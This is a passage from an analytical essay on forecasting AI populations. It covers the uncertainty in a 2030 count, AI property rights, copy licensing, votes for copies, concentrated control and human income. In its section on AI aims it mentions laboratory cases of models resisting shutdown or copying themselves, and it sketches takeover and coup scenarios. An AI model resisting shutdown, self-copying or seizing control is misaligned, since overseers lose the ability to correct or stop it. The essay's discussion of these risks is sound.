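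People who score well on these indicators may still judge the distant future poorly. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of discussion, and nobody could tell from past results which group deserved more weight. A sensible compromise is to give people with good short-term records more weight on questions about the next few years, and to publish each group's longer forecasts separately.

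## Finding the assumptions that matter most

Scoring forecasts takes years, but a forecaster can use sensitivity analysis today to find out which inputs cause most of the uncertainty. The simplest version is to change one input at a time, keep the rest fixed and record how far the answer moves. In the 2030 estimates, for example, changing the assumption about running cost moved the answer far more than changing the benchmark for human pace.

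### Dividing up the uncertainty in the 2030 count

The 2030 count is a product of factors, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If the inputs are independent, the variances of those logarithms add. If every span also covers the same number of standard deviations, each input's share of the total variance is its squared span divided by the sum of all the squared spans.

Running cost spans 5.9 orders of magnitude, the difference between 7,814 and 6.1 billion human-equivalents. Capability per token spans 4 orders of magnitude, from 1 to 0.0001. Compute and hours worked together span 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 24. AI systems don't sleep (a factor of 3), four developers might succeed instead of one (a factor of 4), and a developer could move its training chips to inference (a factor of 2). Human pace spans 1.06 orders of magnitude.

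| Input | Span | Share of variance | Span without the weakest cost method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | 5.9 | 65% | 2.4 | 24% |
| Capability per token | 4 | 30% | 4 | 64% |
| Compute and hours worked | 1.4 | 3.5% | 1.4 | 7.5% |
| Human pace | 1.06 | 2% | 1.06 | 4.5% |

The last two columns drop the assumption that running cost rises in proportion to training compute, which recent models almost rule out. The remaining cost methods give estimates between 22 million and 6.1 billion human-equivalents, and capability per token becomes the main source of uncertainty.

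This changes what is worth researching. With the weak method removed, the combined span is 5.0 orders of magnitude, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared individual spans. Halving the span for capability would reduce it to 3.6, while settling the human benchmark completely would only reduce it to 4.9.

But the ranking depends on the spans, which are judgements. The cost span is a gap between methods, and the capability span comes from round numbers that someone considered plausible. An earlier comparison of token traffic with spending suggested that the average token now does between 1/500 and 1/90 of the work that the human benchmark implies. A forecaster who used that range for 2030 would give capability a span of about 0.7. Capability's share would then fall to 6%, and running cost would return to first place with 62%. But the range is probably too narrow for 2030, because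 it comes from 2026 traffic, much of which was chat. Anyone who publishes shares like these should include the spans.

Which assumptions matter most also depends on the forecast's date. If the population grows between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold a year after 2030, uncertainty about the growth rate adds a span of 2.2 orders of magnitude to a forecast for 2040 and 6.7 to one for 2060. It would then account for about 16% of the variance in the 2040 forecast and 64% in the 2060 forecast.

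All these shares assume that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful. Larger models usually cost more to run and get more done with each token. If the correlation between cost and capability is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, their effects partly cancel, and the combined span falls from 5.0 to 3.9. Learning the true capability would then remove about half of the variance, but learning the true running cost would remove only about 1%, because a higher cost would usually be offset by higher capability.

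The simple shares in the table don't capture this at all. When several inputs are correlated, or a limit such as electricity matters only in some futures, the practical method is simulation. The forecaster draws thousands of combinations of inputs that could plausibly occur together and calculates the count for each. Then they fix one input, redraw the others from values that could plausibly occur with it, and see how much the spread of counts narrows. The forecaster still has to choose the correlations, with little data to base them on.

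### Whether AI systems can own property

Two worlds could each have 22 million human-equivalents and still be very different societies, for example if one company owned all the systems in the first and the systems owned themselves in the second. No variance calculation for the count would show this difference. The remaining assumptions concern differences of this kind, and ownership comes first because several others depend on it.

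Today people and companies own AI systems and keep what the systems earn. An AI system with its own money could rent its own chips. This would reverse two earlier forecasts. One is that human demand limits the AI population. The other is that an AI culture people dislike will struggle to survive, because people pay for the hardware.

The argument for allowing AI personhood is mostly about deterrence. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) cites the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who think that advanced systems may need property and contracts before courts can hold them accountable. A fine deters only an agent that has something to lose. If an AI system needed money or compute to pursue its goals, the threat of a judge taking either away might deter it, whether or not it was conscious. Courts routinely fine corporations, which aren't conscious either. The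 commentary includes the caveat that this comparison is imperfect, because corporations are run by people who fear prison and angry shareholders.

However, if AI systems can own property, companies could use them to avoid liability. Suppose a firm hands its riskiest work to an AI system with $1,000 in its account. The victim of a million-dollar accident could then collect only $1,000. AI systems could also save much more of their income than people do. If they start with 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows 20% a year relative to everyone else's, they will own about half of it after 25 years.

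Lawmakers are moving both toward and away from legal personhood for AI, which would include the right to own property. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned it. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the Tennessee bill cited AI chief executives and chatbots standing for public office. They wanted to exclude AI from the legal meaning of "life" as well as "person". The House passed a version that covers only "person" by 93 votes to 2, and it became law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

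Delaware, where many American companies register, is considering the opposite. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a new kind of company for autonomous AI systems, which the state plans to test under relaxed rules. It argues that a legal identity would give victims a clear target for damages. Neither author is neutral, since Nay runs an AI company and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Argentina's government has sent Congress a bill for companies that AI agents could run without shareholders. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that a human would still have to answer for such a company's debts.

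The American bans mainly stop judges from granting rights to AI systems, which had none in those states anyway. AI Frontiers also notes that the bans don't settle whether AI agents can run a corporation that is itself a legal person. In a company with human shareholders and AI managers, people would keep the profits, but AI systems would decide how to spend most of the money. That arrangement seems much more likely by 2030 than AI systems owning property outright.

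### Whether copying needs a licence

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) defends limits on copying with a thought experiment in which people can make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Some people would make far more children than they could support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Governments would probably issue a limited number of permits, or require parents to post a bond that covers each child's needs. If these rules would be acceptable for people, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

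A bond would reverse the forecast that most copies will be short-lived. A copy that costs $2 an hour to run costs $17,520 a year, so a bond covering ten years would be about $175,000. Employers wouldn't post that for a ten-minute task, so they would make fewer copies and keep them running.

Licences could also change who profits from AI labour. In an earlier example, a chip shortage held the price of AI work at about $5.70 an hour when it cost $2 to provide, and the chips' owners kept the difference. A government that issued permits for the same amount of labour could auction them and collect that $3.70. If it gave the permits to existing companies instead, they would keep the money.

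The best argument against licensing is how intrusive enforcement would be. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think society would need to be able to govern the use of any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest AI inspectors that report crimes and then erase their memory of everything else they saw. Many people would find this intolerable even if the inspectors worked perfectly. Licensing would also mean giving up useful work, and countries that allowed unrestricted copying would gain an advantage.

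The four state bans deal with legal status and leave copying to developers, who decide whether to release a model's weights. Licensing every instance is hard to imagine, since the hypothetical fleet in the first section starts 72 million instances a day. Licensing each large data centre would be much easier to check, but it wouldn't protect individual copies.

### Whether copies get legal standing or votes

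Legal standing for AI systems can mean things such as the right to sue, protection from harm, or the right to vote. The right to vote would change society the most, because AI systems are easy to copy and each copy could have a vote.

Suppose 100 million people vote in an election, 60 million for one party and 40 million for the other. A company that backs the losing party needs slightly more than 20 million extra votes. If every running copy of an AI could vote, and each copy cost $2 an hour to run, the company could get those votes for about $40 million by running the copies for an hour on election day. A rule that copies must run for a year before voting would raise the cost to about $350 billion. That would stop most companies, though perhaps not a rich government interfering in another country's election.

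Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. One modification they suggested earlier is to make people share their vote with their copies. Someone with 20 million copies would still control only one vote, and a company, which has no vote to share, would gain no votes by making minds.

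The case for political rights for AI systems starts from fairness. Shulman and Bostrom argue that two beings that function in the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. They warn that people once defended oppressing many human groups with arguments that now look indefensible. But they also think that equal status can be compatible with unequal treatment. For example, a law could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. AI Frontiers adds that voting might teach AI systems civic norms. That argument is less convincing, because a model's makers can train it to vote for them.

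*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom discuss minds that each get far more well-being from resources than a human does, but the first reason they give for expecting such minds is that digital minds can multiply quickly. Rapid copying increases the minds' combined claim to resources without increasing any individual's claim. Large populations and large individual claims need different policies. A limit on copying would address the first, but it wouldn't help if a single mind had a thousand times a human's claim to resources.

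Public opinion depends heavily on which right is at stake. Mogensen and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which only about a third of American adults accepted or leaned towards legal personhood for sentient AI. In a 2023 survey, 57.4% of respondents supported welfare standards for sentient AI. Neither result shows that people would accept AI voters.

Some legislators want to rule out AI consciousness as well as personhood. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient", and a Missouri bill is similar. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that when the Ohio sponsor was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image. Neither bill is among the four that have passed. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found that many of these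 bills share nearly identical text and have met almost no organised opposition.

Companies may get some of the benefits of AI personhood without anyone granting it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), which opposes AI personhood, reports that defendants in American lawsuits over chatbot conversations now claim free-speech protection. The institute thinks this comes very close to treating the chatbot as a person.

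AI systems therefore look extremely unlikely to get the vote in the United States by 2030. The bans are weaker evidence about 2060, since legislatures can repeal them and only four states have them. Giving copies the vote would reverse any forecast that people will keep political control simply because they are citizens and AI systems aren't.

### Whether one actor controls most systems

At the growth rates assumed earlier, two developers could hold about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. Caviola and Saad likewise found that experts expect companies to lead the first decade of digital mind production, mostly in a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China. Training costs favour large companies, and a company with better AI workers could use them to improve its next model.

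Open models are the main reason to expect the opposite. Anyone with enough chips can run one, and companies that fall behind have an incentive to release their weights. Governments could also break up a dominant company or build their own systems.

The number of controllers can differ from the number of lineages. If a thousand companies all run one open model, control is spread widely, but a single flaw could affect all of them. If one company runs ten unrelated models, they are less likely to fail together, but that company controls them all.

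Concentration matters most for politics. Suppose a ruler gives an illegal order that 100 officials must carry out, and each official independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.6%. If the ruler replaces the officials with 100 copies of a model that also has a 5% chance of refusing, and the copies always decide alike, that chance rises to 95%. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want several parts of society to share control of any autonomous police or military force, to prevent coups.

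Some people would still prefer fewer controllers. Bostrom and Shulman warn that in unregulated competition, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run could override the values of governments and voters. A single controller could stop that competition, and could enforce copying limits far more easily than a thousand rivals could. The disagreement is partly about which danger is worse. A forecaster who expects one controller should reverse the forecast that competition drives prices down to running cost, and expect institutions to change very slowly once that controller is secure.

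### Whether AI aims follow human wishes

Whether a larger AI population would be good for people depends on the assumption that AI systems share their operators' goals. If they do, doubling their number roughly doubles the work that operators can call on, but if they don't, it may double the number of rivals for chips and electricity.

The arguments on each side are the same as in the earlier debate about domestication. Developers and customers favour obedient systems, but the laboratory cases of models resisting shutdown or copying themselves show that ordinary training doesn't guarantee obedience.

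Copying an AI system makes a mistake in its goal more serious, because the copies may all work together toward the wrong goal. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if a system's goal doesn't refer to the system itself, every copy has the same goal. A million copies that want to cure malaria can all cooperate, whereas copies that each want to own the most computers will compete with each other. Cooperation also makes the copies more useful if the developer got the goal right.

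Obedience wouldn't settle whose wishes the systems follow. An AI workforce that perfectly served one dictator would satisfy the assumption but leave everyone else with less influence. Obedience also might not be good for the systems themselves. Mogensen and colleagues ask readers to imagine being a digital mind whose captors watch it constantly and alter its personality until it wants only to obey them. Bostrom and Shulman add that consent would be a poor safeguard, because an unusually compliant mind could agree to be copied into an enormous underclass.

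Addressing one of these problems may make the other worse. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants thought that better control of AI aims would reduce the need for coercion, while others thought that monitoring and shutdowns could harm digital minds. Participants showed little agreement on which effect would be larger.

### Whether people keep income and political power

People currently own nearly all wealth, and if the economy grows enough, even a tiny share of it could support everyone in luxury. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that benefit more from the same resources, and giving humans 0.01% and the digital minds the rest. They think the third could be more than 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view, because AI would make the world so much richer.

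For 0.01% of the economy to equal all of today's output, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold. At 3% a year this would take about 310 years, at 10% about 97, and with annual doubling about 13. If AI systems gained most of the world's resources before then, people could be much poorer than they are now. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a much larger human share, such as 10% of accessible resources and wealth. A 10% share would equal today's whole economy after only tenfold growth.

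A basic income might not protect people either, if digital minds had an equal claim to it. Suppose a government spends $10 trillion a year on payments to a billion people, or $10,000 each. If it adds 10 million digital minds and their number doubles every year, there will be more than 10 billion of them after ten years, and each recipient will get about $890. That could be far too little for a person, even if it is plenty for a digital mind. A growing economy could raise the budget, but if copies earn barely enough to cover their running costs, they will add little tax revenue. To protect people, a state would have to limit copying or treat humans differently from digital minds.

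Wealth is also hard to keep without political power. Bostrom and Shulman worry that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might become more frequent as a digital society speeds up. If such upheavals now come once a century and society speeds up a hundredfold, they would come about once a year, and someone who lives to 80 would face 80 of them. To have a 90% chance of keeping their property throughout, they would need a 99.87% chance of keeping it each time. Politics might not speed up that much, since armies, factories and human officials would still take time to act. But the calculation shows why anyone who forecasts a comfortable retirement for humans must also forecast that the law will be stable.

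One proposed protection is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold human rights and property. This might work, but people's security would then depend on the previous assumption about AI aims.

So far people have kept both income and power. AI agents handle about 1% of the work suitable for them, according to an estimate quoted earlier, and elected humans passed the personhood bans. Both facts are weak evidence about a world where AI systems do most of the work. If people lost their income, the forecasts in which abundance encourages larger families would fail, and so would the argument that people can reject harmful culture by refusing to pay for it.

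### Assumptions and outcomes

Each row below shows the likely effect of changing one assumption while the others stay as they are today. The entries are judgements, and "inequality" means inequality among people.

| Change | Number of AI systems | Inequality | Diversity | Human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems can own property | Higher, if they buy chips for themselves | Unclear, as human owners lose income too | Higher, if systems pursue their own interests | Lower |
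| Copying needs a licence | Lower | Lower if the state shares the revenue, higher if a few firms hold the permits | Lower if only large firms qualify | Higher |
| Each copy gets a vote | Much higher, since copies bring power | Depends on who makes the copies | Lower, if the biggest lineage wins | Much lower |
| One actor controls most systems | Lower, if it restricts supply to keep prices up | Higher | Lower | Lower for nearly everyone else |
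| AI aims stop following human wishes | Unclear, as people may shut systems down | Unclear | Lower if all copies share one goal | Lower |
| People lose income and political power | Little direct effect | Higher, if a few owners remain rich | Lower, as people can support fewer human cultures | Much lower |

The assumptions in these rows interact, so their effects can't be added together. Giving copies votes would reduce human influence much less if copying were strictly licensed. Owning property might make AI systems with unwanted aims more law-abiding, because they would have something to lose, or it might fund their attempt to take control. Six assumptions with two settings each give 64 possible societies, so a forecaster should work out the few most likely ones instead of changing one row at a time.

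A forecaster can decide which assumption deserves the most attention by adapting the variance formula for yes-or-no outcomes. If an assumption has probability p of changing, and the change would alter an outcome's probability by d, it contributes p × (1 − p) × d² to the variance. Suppose votes for copies have a 2% chance and would cut the probability that people keep political control by 60 percentage points, while control by a single actor has a 40% chance and would cut it by 30 points. Votes for copies then contribute 0.007, and control by a single actor contributes 0.022. On these invented numbers, control by a single actor deserves about three times as much weight in the forecast, even though votes for copies would have twice the effect.
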